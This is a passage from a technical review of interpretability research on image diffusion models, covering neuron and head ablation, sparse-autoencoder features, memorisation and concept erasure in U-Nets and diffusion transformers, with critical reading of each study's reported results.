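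In each of these layers, they weakened three heads at a time. Weakening the three highest-scoring heads greatly reduced copying, weakening three random heads had a moderate effect, and weakening the three lowest-scoring heads had almost none. Their final method is milder because it removes only the part of a head's output that points along the difference between its outputs with and without the caption. Applied to the top three heads in each of the first four layers, the method lowered the average similarity to the training images from 0.51 to 0.16. The CLIP score fell from 0.30 to 0.26 for the memorised captions but did not change for ordinary captions.

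The first four layers clearly matter most, but the other twelve also contribute. Treating those twelve instead lowered the similarity to 0.22, but the CLIP score was also much lower (0.19).

Every value neuron belongs to one head, so Lian and colleagues could compare their selected heads with NeMo's neurons. The heads contained 61.4% of those neurons, or 77.1% counting only the first four layers. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has eight heads per layer, so if the comparison used the usual three per layer, random heads would contain 37.5% of the neurons in those four layers on average. The overlap is real but looser than "a few heads" suggests. Both methods also started from the original captions, so the overlap could reflect how a caption triggers the copying, even if neither method found where the picture is stored.

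### Blocking a route is not the same as finding the store

The two sides disagree more about how to describe their results than about the results themselves. Suppose neuron A responds to a picture's caption, neuron B responds to some other input, and either can cause a group of later weights, C, to generate the picture. Switching off A stops the caption from producing the picture, while switching off a random neuron has no effect. A search that starts from the caption finds A, and one that starts from the other input finds B, so the two searches have no neurons in common. These results would occur even if the picture were stored entirely in C.

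NeMo and the head study show that changing a small set of units can be enough to block the usual route to a picture. *Finding Dori* shows that other routes exist and that they differ at the start. It does not show that the picture itself is spread through the network, because the routes could still meet in C. Comparing activations at later steps would not settle this by itself, because the noisy image already contains the picture by then, and that alone would make the activations similar. The researcher would also have to run the same noisy image with an unrelated prompt to see how much of the similarity comes from the image.

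For ordinary concepts, self-correction can bring a tree back after its units are ablated, even if the network has no second copy of the concept elsewhere. If the tree does not return, the experiment shows only that the ablation blocks trees for that one prompt. To support a claim about storage, ablating the same units would also have to prevent trees for other prompts, or in scenes such as a park that usually include trees even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

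## Are sparse features better units than neurons?

Ablating the units for trees can also damage pictures that contain no trees, because a single neuron may encode several concepts. The features learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an alternative unit. The SAE that isolated a nudity feature worked on the text encoder, but since 2024 researchers have also trained SAEs on the denoiser's activations. These activations change with the noise level, and the methods differ mainly in how they handle this variation.

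### Why one neuron responds to several concepts

*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) starts from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has channels by giving each concept a direction instead of a channel. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart: a tree as (1, 0), a dog as (−0.5, 0.87) and a car as (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three concepts, and the second responds to dogs and cars with opposite signs. Setting the second neuron to zero turns both the dog and the car into (−0.5, 0), so later layers receive the same input for both. Subtracting the dog direction instead removes only the dog.

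An SAE learns such directions from a large collection of activations. If x is the vector of a layer's activations at one image position, the encoder computes feature activations z and the decoder rebuilds x from them:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction f of one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α · L_aux

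where the second term makes features that have long been inactive help to reduce the remaining error, so that fewer go unused. Some SAEs have no TopK step and instead penalise the total activation, with the objective ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. Neither objective involves labels, so researchers still have to check whether a feature matches anything people recognise.

Tinaz and colleagues used 5,120 features for 1,280 channels, with 10 or 20 active at each position. The SAE processes each position separately, so each feature, like a channel, has an activation map that researchers can compare with the outlines of objects.

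### Removing and inserting a feature

To change a feature, researchers add a multiple of its direction to the original activations:

x′ = x + a · f

Setting a to −z removes the feature's contribution, and a positive a inserts more of it. Editing x instead of x̂ preserves whatever the SAE does not reproduce. The edit can also cover only part of the image, as when Bau and colleagues inserted door units at one spot.

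Many edits described as ablations do more than remove the feature. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) replaces z with γ·μ·z wherever z is above its average, where μ is the feature's average activation on images of the concept and γ is negative. If z is 3, μ is 2 and γ is −1, the new activation is −6, so the edit subtracts 9f, whereas exact removal would subtract 3f. If the concept then disappears, the model may have needed the feature, or the edit may have pushed the activations far outside their usual range.

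Classifier-free guidance complicates inserting a feature because the denoiser runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once without. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) found that adding a feature to both runs largely cancels its effect, so they add it to the run with the prompt and subtract it from the other. If adding the feature shifts either run's prediction by δ, adding it to both shifts the guided prediction by δ, while using opposite signs shifts it by (1 + 2w)δ, where w is the guidance weight. At w = 4, the second shift is nine times as large.

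### A model that needs only one step

Surkov and colleagues largely avoided the problem of time by studying SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of SDXL that generates an image in one to four steps. With a single step, each feature has one activation map per image, and no later step can undo an edit. This is close to how a GAN works. David Bau, who led the GAN work, coauthored the study.

They trained a separate SAE for each of four transformer blocks, the parts of the U-Net that contain its attention layers. Each SAE was trained on the updates that its block adds to its input, collected from 1.5 million prompts. They then painted features onto regions of a picture and found that one block mainly affects composition, another local details, and a third colour and style. The fourth block, at the bottleneck, had no clear role, and editing it had less effect.

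Without retraining, the same SAEs also reproduced most of the variation in the activations of SDXL Turbo with four steps and the original SDXL with 20. The active features changed little from one step to the next after the start of the run, though small changes can add up. These results show that the learned directions still describe the activations at other noise levels, but not that a given feature has the same effect on the picture throughout.

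### A dictionary for each timestep

Tinaz and colleagues instead trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.4 (t = 1, 0.5 and 0 on their scale). At each time, they covered three blocks at or near the bottleneck, with and without the prompt. Their study is the closest successor to GAN dissection because it labels features with segmentation masks and then intervenes on them.

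To label the features, they generated images from 40,000 prompts and used three existing networks to name, locate and outline the objects. They scaled each feature's activation map from 0 to 1 and used the area above 0.1 as its mask. If the mask overlapped an object with an IoU above 0.5, the feature was given that object's name. A feature can have several names, and the average of their word vectors represents its overall meaning.

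An IoU threshold of 0.5 is far above the 0.04 or 0.05 used in GAN dissection, but they are not directly comparable. GAN dissection computes one IoU over about 1,000 images, while the 0.5 threshold apparently applies to each image separately. A feature that usually misses churches could therefore still be labeled "church" because it happened to overlap them well in a few images.

Not all features matched objects. Some were active almost uniformly across the image and seemed to represent style or setting. Others were active only in particular corners or along the edges, whatever the picture showed. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the SAE uses these to reduce its error when it can't find enough meaningful features.

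They then tried to predict the layout of the finished picture from the features. To find a church, for example, they took the most active features at each position, combined their word vectors and compared the result with the vector for "church". The positions with high similarity formed the predicted mask. At the first step, features from the bottleneck predicted where the objects named in 5,000 test prompts would appear with a mean IoU of about 0.26, although the predicted clean image at that step showed nothing recognisable. Accuracy rose until about the middle of the run and then levelled off.

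The first-step result supports the suspicion that Baranchuk and colleagues found activations at high t uninformative because those activations came from noised photographs. Still, a score of 0.26 does not indicate much precision. In DAAM's tests, a mask covering the whole image scored about 0.2. Those were different images, but a similar baseline here would leave only a small gain.

Two kinds of intervention at the bottleneck tested what the features do. The first increased an object's features in one quarter of the image and reduced them elsewhere. A segmentation network checked whether the object's centre lay in that quarter, for ten objects including a dog, a book and a banana. The second, a style edit, added a feature for a cartoon look, a beach or a painting at every position, and counted as a success if the image's CLIP similarity to the concept increased. LPIPS measured how much the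 style edits changed the image.

| Stage of the intervention | Object in the chosen quarter (%) | Successful style edits (%) | Average gain in CLIP similarity | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80 | 69 | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35 | 93 | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23 | 78 | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Chance would put the object in the right quarter 25% of the time, so only the early intervention clearly controlled its position. In one middle-stage example, the edit turned a teacup in the chosen quarter into a book but left the large book outside that quarter in place. Early style edits changed the composition without producing the style, and late ones altered only small textures. The late success rate of 78% overstates how well those edits worked, because any increase in similarity, however small, counts as a success.

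These interventions differed in strength as well as stage. The strength setting for moving objects was 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 late, so the early edit had an advantage. A stronger edit in the middle might not have helped, though, since the edit at 400 already distorted the pictures. Tinaz and colleagues suggest that the early edits needed this much strength because information bypasses the bottleneck through the skip connections and the run without the prompt.

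Separate dictionaries complicate the style comparison, because feature 1,722 at one timestep has no connection with feature 1,722 at another. Tinaz and colleagues chose the style features for the middle stage by looking at images, then used word vectors to find the nearest match at the other two. Labels were also less coherent at the first step, where names for the same feature had an average similarity of 0.588, compared with 0.664 at the last step. Style edits may therefore have worked best in the middle partly because the features there were better chosen.

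The experiments also measure where an object ends up, not how much of it disappears when only its features are removed, so they don't provide an average causal effect like the one for GAN units.

### One dictionary for the whole run

Researchers can follow one feature from step to step if all the steps share a dictionary. Cywiński and Deja trained two SAEs, one for objects and one for styles, each on activations from all 50 steps of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model. They scored each feature at each timestep by its share of the total activation on images with the concept, minus its share on images without it. If a feature accounts for 5% of the activation on dog images and 1% on the others, its score for dogs is 0.04. Most features scored near zero for any given concept. Because the scores depend on the timestep, the features chosen for removal can change during the run even though the dictionary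 stays fixed.

The SAE's training prompts covered the same 20 objects and 50 styles as the benchmark used to test erasure. This range is narrow, so the features may be cleaner than those an SAE would learn from more varied images.

Pooling the steps gives the SAE no information about how noisy its input is. In models that use a transformer instead of a U-Net, *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by scaling and shifting the SAE's input according to the timestep. The same feature can then describe activations whose size or average changes with the noise.

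Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, give each feature a time course instead. They record the bottleneck activations at six points in a run and join them into one long vector for each image position. An SAE trained directly on these vectors would mostly describe content that carries over from one point to the next. To avoid this, they fit a linear prediction of each set of activations from the previous one and keep only the residual:

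rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

If the model predicts that a channel will fall from 10 to 9, but it rises to 12, the residual is 3. The SAE receives the first activations and the residuals that follow. A tree that appears at the third point and then stays produces a large residual mainly at that point, so one feature can record its arrival.

With this method, 64% of features had at least three fifths of their time profile at a single transition, compared with 4% for an SAE trained on the unprocessed vectors. Much of this gap depends on how the profile is measured. When Yeung and colleagues used simple differences between neighbouring points instead of the fitted predictions, the figures were 59% for this method and 37% for the SAE trained on unprocessed vectors.

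They also tested timing by switching the prompt at one of four known points and asking a classifier to identify the point from the changes in the features. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The classifier was right 45% of the time with the new SAE, 35% with a dictionary pooled over timesteps, and 31% with the SAE trained on unprocessed vectors. Separate SAEs for each timestep reached 63%, because the timestep is obvious from which SAE's features changed, but they can't follow a feature over time.

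The new SAE records changes well but explains less of the variance in the activations themselves, 47% against 58% for the SAE trained on unprocessed vectors. Yeung and colleagues also acknowledge that a feature's time course shows when and where the feature changes but does not establish its meaning or causal role.

*SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) uses one dictionary of 10,240 features for four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL. Small adapters adjust for differences between blocks, and another component adjusts for the timestep. The shared SAE left 40.0% of the variance unexplained, compared with 49.2% for four separate SAEs like those of Surkov and colleagues. But those four ran on a single step of SDXL Turbo, so the two figures come from different activations.

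The shared dictionary shows how the features for a concept change. In the earliest of the four blocks, the overlap between each step's five most important features and those of the first step fell from 0.746 to 0.485 over the run. Activity also moved gradually from this block towards later ones. Small changes between consecutive steps, like those Surkov and colleagues found, can therefore add up to a substantial one.

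In the erasure test, Lei and Yao removed ten features per block from SDXL on 142 prompts that tend to produce nudity. Images with detected nudity fell from 59 to 1, and the detector had flagged a bare foot in the remaining image. SPACE, the sparse edit of cross-attention weights, left 16 such images on the same prompts. The intervention on features subtracts up to five times each feature's contribution, so this too is more than an ablation. The count also doesn't measure how well the images match the rest of their prompts.

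Effects on related content were easy to find. One feature was among the top ten for cats, dogs and horses, and its activation followed the animal's body. It seems to represent four-legged animals, so suppressing it to remove horses could also affect cats. Erasing a horse or a motorcycle sometimes put a person with a similar outline in its place. Removing a green truck left green in the background. Styles were harder to erase, and even suppressing 50 features per block didn't remove them completely, though it did weaken them.

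The chosen features also depended on the starting noise. Across random seeds, the top-ten lists had an average overlap of 0.525, or about seven shared features out of ten. For the separate one-step SAEs, the overlap was 0.737, or eight to nine shared features.

### Tying a feature to a named concept

To tie each concept to a single feature, *SAEmnesia* picks the feature that already matches the concept best and trains it further with the additional loss

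−log σ(v)

where v is the chosen feature's activation before TopK and σ squeezes it into a value between 0 and 1. For a training example labelled "bear", the loss is 2.13 if v is −2 and 0.13 if v is 2, so training pushes the bear feature up. A second term discourages object features and style features from rising and falling together.

On the same benchmark as SAeUron, this improved object results by 9.22% and reduced the search for settings by 96.67%. It also improved accuracy by 28.4% when removing nine objects one after another. The average score for objects and styles together was 94.85%.

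These are useful gains for erasure, but the training creates the link between one concept and one feature, so the link doesn't show that the diffusion model itself uses a single direction for bears. The labels also come from the prompts, so positions showing the background of a bear picture apparently count as "bear" too. A feature trained this way may work well for turning the concept on or off across the whole picture but locate the animal poorly.

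*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) names features at the U-Net bottleneck of models trained on faces, dogs and churches. It first trains an SAE with 65,536 features, then uses CLIP, much as Asyrp does, to train a matrix that turns feature activations into an edit such as a smile. The feature with the largest weight in this matrix is named the smile feature.

They measure precision by dividing the change in the target attribute by the average change in all other attributes. They also tested how well a simple classifier could detect each attribute from the best feature alone or from the best 16, where guessing gives 50%:

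| Attribute | Precision, Concept Sliders | Precision, Asyrp | Precision, CASL | Accuracy with 1 feature (%) | Accuracy with 16 features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.95 | 3.20 | 4.47 | 67.1 | 99.3 |
| Big nose | 1.04 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 67.5 | 81.8 |
| Young | 0.94 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 65.5 | 85.5 |
| Beard | 0.92 | 1.74 | 2.16 | 75.7 | 92.9 |
| Blond hair | 0.76 | 1.17 | 1.39 | 67.7 | 93.8 |

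CASL had the highest precision for all five attributes, even with three more methods in the comparison. But each value comes from only 32 images, and the spread is large (4.47 ± 2.32 for smiling), so most of the differences from Asyrp could be due to chance.

The single features are also weak detectors. One identifies smiles 67% of the time, so it can hardly contain all the information about smiling, although editing it alone was more precise than editing several features.

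CASL's smile edit is weak evidence about the SAE's features. CASL multiplies the smile feature's activation by a column of the trained matrix and adds the result to the bottleneck, without using the feature's own direction f. The edit's success could therefore come mostly from the trained vector, as with a rank-one concept slider.

### What the dictionary leaves out

None of these SAEs reproduces the activations exactly. Tinaz and colleagues' SAEs explained between 36% and 78% of the variance, depending on the block, the timestep, the prompt and the number of active features. The unexplained part could also contain information about trees, and interventions usually preserve that part. If a tree still appears after every tree feature is removed, it might therefore depend on information the SAE didn't capture. A researcher could check by removing the unexplained part as well, though this might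 damage the whole picture.

A larger dictionary improves reconstruction, but there is no natural size at which to stop. In the CASL experiments, increasing the number of features from 8,192 to 262,144 reduced the squared error from 0.0927 to 0.0056. The number of features with an average activation above a small threshold rose from about 520 to about 1,020, although their share of the dictionary fell from 6.32% to 0.39%, which by itself would suggest a sparser description.

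Dictionary size probably also affects what the features mean. A small dictionary might have one feature for four-legged animals, and a larger one separate features for cats, dogs and horses. These studies measured how size affects reconstruction, not whether the same features reappear. A claim that the model has "a dog feature" is therefore always relative to a particular dictionary, whereas a neuron exists regardless of the researcher's method.

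### Features, neurons and plain directions

Surkov and colleagues made the most direct comparison with neurons. They generated two pictures from the same noise with slightly different prompts, such as one for a pig and one for a bunny, and used a segmentation network to outline the animals. They then ran the bunny prompt again, subtracting some of the bunny's most distinctive features and adding some of the pig's. They tested nine kinds of edit, with 20 to 47 examples of each, using SDXL Turbo with four steps.

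For eight of the nine kinds, SAE features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than neurons did for the same amount of change in the image. But the neurons came from the fully connected layers inside each block, while the features describe the block's complete update, so some of the advantage could come from where the edit was made rather than from the choice of unit.

The same experiment included a method without an SAE, which subtracted the bunny's activations and added the pig's. SAE features did better for the same eight kinds of edit, but Surkov and colleagues call this simple method highly effective. As they transferred more features, the SAE edit approached the simple method's edit. The benefit of the SAE is that a researcher can transfer part of the difference and see which features it consists of. Yeung and colleagues similarly found that most differences in steering between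 their SAE designs were within the margin of error.

Deleting an object, which is the closest of the nine kinds of edit to an ablation, was the exception. In a common failure, the object moved to another part of the picture, presumably because it was still in the prompt.

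## Do the methods work on diffusion transformers?

Most of the experiments used U-Nets, but many newer image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Z-Image, use a transformer as the denoiser. A transformer lacks the U-Net's low-resolution bottleneck and skip connections, and the text reaches the image by different routes. Some editing methods still work after small changes, but others depend on parts of the U-Net that a transformer doesn't have.

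### What replaces the U-Net

A diffusion transformer cuts the noisy latent grid into patches and turns each patch into a vector, called an image token. The tokens pass through a stack of blocks, each with attention and feed-forward layers. In a standard design, the number of image tokens stays the same throughout, so every block works at the same spatial resolution.

A diffusion transformer is easier to divide when it has no long skip connections. Later blocks then receive only the tokens that leave the current block, plus the timestep and any text that enters each block separately. A cut between two blocks therefore splits the denoiser in two, much like a cut in a GAN generator. The sampler still uses xₜ directly, though, and runs the network many times.

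Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, and Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, describe three ways of combining text and image:

| Design | Examples | Text tokens | Query, key and value weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | PixArt-α, SANA | Stay fixed while the image reads them | Separate for text and image |
| Dual-stream | Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX | Change from block to block | Separate (in FLUX, only in the earlier blocks) |
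| Single-stream | Z-Image, HunyuanImage-3.0 | Change from block to block | Shared |

Information can also enter a diffusion transformer through adaptive layer normalisation, which rescales and shifts the channels of every token. DiT-XL receives both the timestep and the object class this way (*Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, 2026). Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use a similar route for a summary of the prompt. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) had to edit this route as well as the main text input to remove concepts effectively.

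### Bottleneck directions lose their site

No single block of a transformer stands out the way the bottleneck does in a U-Net. A smile direction may exist in the tokens of some middle block, but a researcher would have to search 28 blocks in PixArt-α or 57 in FLUX to find it.

The asymmetric update in Asyrp doesn't depend on the U-Net. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use rectified flow, where the noisy image is (1 − t)x₀ + tε and the network predicts the velocity v = ε − x₀. The sampler moves from t to a lower level t′ by

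x′ = x − (t − t′) · v

A shift Δv added to the prediction at t = 0.50 nearly cancels here too, moving the image at t′ = 0.48 by only 0.02 times Δv. Applying the shift to the predicted clean image alone moves the image at t′ by 0.26 times Δv, or 13 times as far. The same remedy could therefore work once someone finds a suitable place for the edit.

### Which blocks read the name?

Zarei and colleagues looked for the blocks that bring a named person, character or style into the picture. For each text token j and image token i, they measured how much the text token adds to the image token:

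contribution(i, j) = ‖Σ aₕ(i, j) · vₕ(j) · Oₕ‖

The sum is over the attention heads h. Here a is the attention weight, v is the text token's value vector and O is the head's output matrix. This measure accounts for the size of the value vector as well as the attention weight. They averaged the contributions over image positions, prompts and starting noises, then ranked the blocks.

To test the ranking, they gave the top blocks a neutral prompt. For example, the top blocks received "a character walking through a desert" while the other blocks received "the Batman walking through a desert". LocoGen used a similar swap in U-Nets but tested only adjacent layers.

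In PixArt-α, withholding the artist's name from four of the 28 blocks pushed about 80% of artists below a threshold for recognisable style. For Picasso, the name had to be withheld from six to eight blocks, and for Van Gogh from about twelve. In FLUX, the swap removed celebrities, landmarks and copyrighted characters more easily than animals, which seem to depend on more blocks.

The 80% figure depends heavily on the threshold. In a separate test with six blocks, the average style similarity fell only from 0.848 to 0.778. An exhaustive search of the 28 possible windows of adjacent blocks lowered it to 0.767, so Zarei and colleagues' ranking came close with far less computation.

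The FLUX results are harder to interpret because text tokens change from block to block. Zarei and colleagues ran the model a second time with the neutral prompt and copied its text tokens into the chosen blocks. If those tokens then pass into the next block, that block also receives a neutral prompt, and the test no longer isolates the effect of the chosen blocks.

The ranking also helped with fine-tuning. Training only five blocks of PixArt-α removed artists' styles about as well as training every block, did less damage to other content and used about 30% less memory. As with U-Nets, this result doesn't show that those blocks store the style.

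### Closed-form edits when the text changes

UCE's new key and value matrices work throughout a U-Net run because the text embeddings stay fixed. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, attention also updates the text tokens using the image. Later blocks therefore receive a vector for "Van Gogh" that varies with the image and the timestep, so UCE's formula no longer guarantees the output.

Kumar and colleagues tested UCE and LocoEdit on both models and on two sizes of Infinity, an autoregressive generator. Infinity predicts an image as a sequence of bits, from coarse scales to fine ones, instead of removing noise. Its text embeddings stay fixed and enter through cross-attention, so both edits apply directly. Methods such as ESD, which depend on the denoising process, don't carry over in the same way.

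LocoEdit's usual search for the controlling layers also assumes fixed text. For the two diffusion transformers, Kumar and colleagues instead zeroed the key and value projections in windows of three layers and measured the drop in CLIP score over 100 ordinary captions. This test selected layers 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and layers 1 to 3 in FLUX. These layers matter for prompts in general, but other layers might matter more for a particular concept.

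Their own method, BLOCK, edits the layer that passes text from the encoder to the image generator. They call this layer a bottleneck, but unlike the U-Net's bottleneck, it carries only the prompt. They replace the layer with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. To erase a concept, they find every feature active for the concept's tokens and change those features' output directions so that the tokens produce the same output as an empty token.

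Suppose feature i has an activation of 4 for the concept, and feature j has an activation of 2 for the empty token. Replacing direction fᵢ with 0.5fⱼ gives 4 × 0.5fⱼ = 2fⱼ, the same as for the empty token. This also changes any other word that activates feature i, so the side effects depend on how many features the concept shares with other words.

The next table gives the percentage of images in which a vision-language model recognised the erased object or, in the last three columns, other objects:

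| Model | Erased, unedited | Erased, LocoEdit | Erased, UCE | Erased, BLOCK | Others, LocoEdit | Others, UCE | Others, BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 15.6 | 32.0 | 85.8 | 82.2 | 93.0 |
| FLUX | 95.3 | 64.3 | 12.6 | 6.8 | 91.2 | 82.3 | 96.6 |
| Infinity-2B | 95.6 | 14.3 | 27.5 | 8.8 | 68.1 | 69.3 | 84.5 |
| Infinity-8B | 96.4 | 11.3 | 24.7 | 9.8 | 70.5 | 69.4 | 95.7 |

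UCE still removes most objects from the diffusion transformers even though the text changes, but it lowers recognition of other objects by about 12 points. LocoEdit removes the target much better from Infinity, where the text stays fixed, than from the other two models. The substitute search for layers could also explain its poor results on those two.

The style score is the share of images that the classifier does not assign to the erased style. The classifier recognised the requested style in only 31.8% of unedited FLUX images, so FLUX would score 68.2% without any editing. UCE scored 67.4% and LocoEdit 66.5%, so neither seems to have had any effect, whereas BLOCK scored 88.6%.

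Kumar and colleagues also tried two of the earlier neuron and feature methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5. After ConceptPrune, the erased object was still recognisable in 42.2% of images, compared with 1.8% in the original tests on version 1.5. SAeUron left it in 35.6% of images but preserved other objects much better (90.1% against 72.3%). These methods can run on a transformer, but we can't predict from their U-Net results how well they will work there.

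### Why erasure breaks single-stream models

In a single-stream model, the same matrices compute queries, keys and values for words and image patches, so an edit meant for a word also changes how the model processes image patches. For example, suppose the original matrix is the identity, and a rank-one edit sends the text vector (1, 0) to (0, 1). The same edit sends an image vector of (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4).

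Jiang and colleagues found that fine-tuning the shared matrices of Z-Image Turbo turned its pictures into noise, even when they changed only one layer. Zeroing the attention paid to a concept's token removed the concept, but a misspelling such as "Eiffle" brought it back. This method let nudity through in 21.8% of cases with prompts designed to produce it, and in 82.8% when the Ring-A-Bell attack altered the prompts.

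Z-Erase uses a low-rank weight change that applies only to text tokens:

H′ = HW + S · H · ΔW

H contains all the tokens, and S is 1 for text tokens and 0 for image tokens. The image tokens keep their original projections, so the change reaches them only when they attend to the text. This restores the separation between text and image weights that UCE relied on, and it stopped earlier fine-tuning methods from collapsing.

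Training pushes the prediction for the concept c away from it, starting from the prediction for an empty prompt:

target = v(∅) − η · [v(c) − v(∅)]

If v(∅) is 0.2, v(c) is 0.5 and η is 2, the target is −0.4. A second term reduces attention to the concept's tokens, and a preservation loss penalises changes to unrelated prompts. The weight λ of the preservation loss adjusts during training:

λ_new = λ − β · [(L_previous − L_current)/α + ε]

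L is the preservation loss, α is the learning rate, β controls how quickly λ changes, and ε is the tolerance. With α and ε both set to 0.001, λ rises whenever the loss grows by more than one millionth in a step. Otherwise λ falls, which allows stronger erasure.

Jiang and colleagues compared methods on the I2P prompts, using their text-only restriction for the baselines as well:

| Method | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score |
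|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Z-Image Turbo | 649 | 26.33 | 31.47 |
| UCE | 157 | 38.38 | 21.66 |
| ESD-u | 362 | 31.96 | 27.13 |
| Zarei and colleagues | 356 | 32.65 | 27.12 |
| Z-Erase | 161 | 26.46 | 31.25 |

UCE removed slightly more nudity than Z-Erase but badly damaged ordinary images, while Z-Erase barely changed their quality. Z-Erase also reduced nudity detections from 628 to 145 on HunyuanImage-3.0.

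Z-Erase was much less convincing for objects such as churches and cats. The score for erased objects fell only from 24.7 to 23.1, while the score for other concepts fell from 32.1 to 28.9. Jiang and colleagues measure balance by subtracting the erased-object score from the score for other concepts. Their table gives Z-Erase a balance of 7.4, but the listed scores give 5.8, compared with 7.4 for the unedited model, so Z-Erase did worse than no editing on this measure. It did better on styles, where the target score fell from 33.6 to 26.1 and the score for other concepts fell only from 27.6 to 26.9.

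In Z-Image, fine-tuning the feed-forward layers had almost no effect on the target concept. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that attention links words to visual content. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, however, CAD erased objects best by zeroing feed-forward weights. Zeroing weights is a different intervention from fine-tuning, so finding out whether the two models differ would require zeroing feed-forward weights in Z-Image too.

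### A signed direction for switching lights

LoRA is easier to transfer because it can adapt any weight matrix. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* uses it to adapt a version of FLUX that edits pictures according to text instructions. The training data was about 320 pairs of pictures of interiors, with a lamp off in one and on in the other, and roughly 90% of the pairs were synthetic.

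Like a concept slider, the adapter has a strength that can be positive or negative. During training, the model makes predictions at strengths +s and −s from the same noisy input. Half their difference, divided by s, gives the adapter's direction:

Δ = [v(+s) − v(−s)] / (2s)

The training examples include switching the lamp on (A) and off (B). The adapter is trained to make the edits and also to minimise ‖Δ_A + Δ_B‖², which encourages opposite directions for the two tasks. If Δ_A is 0.2 and Δ_B is −0.1 at some position, the penalty there is 0.01.

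After training, however, the researchers use the adapter only at positive strength, to turn lamps on. They train a separate adapter to turn them off, because bright light can hide colours and details that the model then has to reconstruct. Flipping the sign of the weights therefore isn't guaranteed to reverse the edit.

The adapter scored 0.608 for turning lights on, against 0.591 for LightLab, a method trained with far more synthetic data. For turning lights off, it scored 0.531 against LightLab's 0.518. These small differences are weak evidence because, judging by the reported percentages, the new adapters were tested on only about 13 and 16 images. The overall score also depends mainly on a language model's judgement and on weights the researchers chose.

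### What remains untried

Some other U-Net experiments have counterparts in transformers. Sammani and colleagues' prompt-switching tests included Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, and TIDE trained SAEs on diffusion transformers. A limited search found no study that scored a transformer's individual neurons against object outlines or ablated them during only part of a run, though such work may exist.

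Dissection should be possible because a feed-forward neuron has one activation per image patch, and together these activations form a map. In a single-stream model, the same neuron also has activations for the text tokens. A researcher could check whether a neuron that is active on tree patches also responds to the word "tree", then switch it off for only the image patches and, separately, for only the text tokens. If the tree disappeared only when the neuron was off for the image patches, the neuron would more likely help to generate trees than to process the word.
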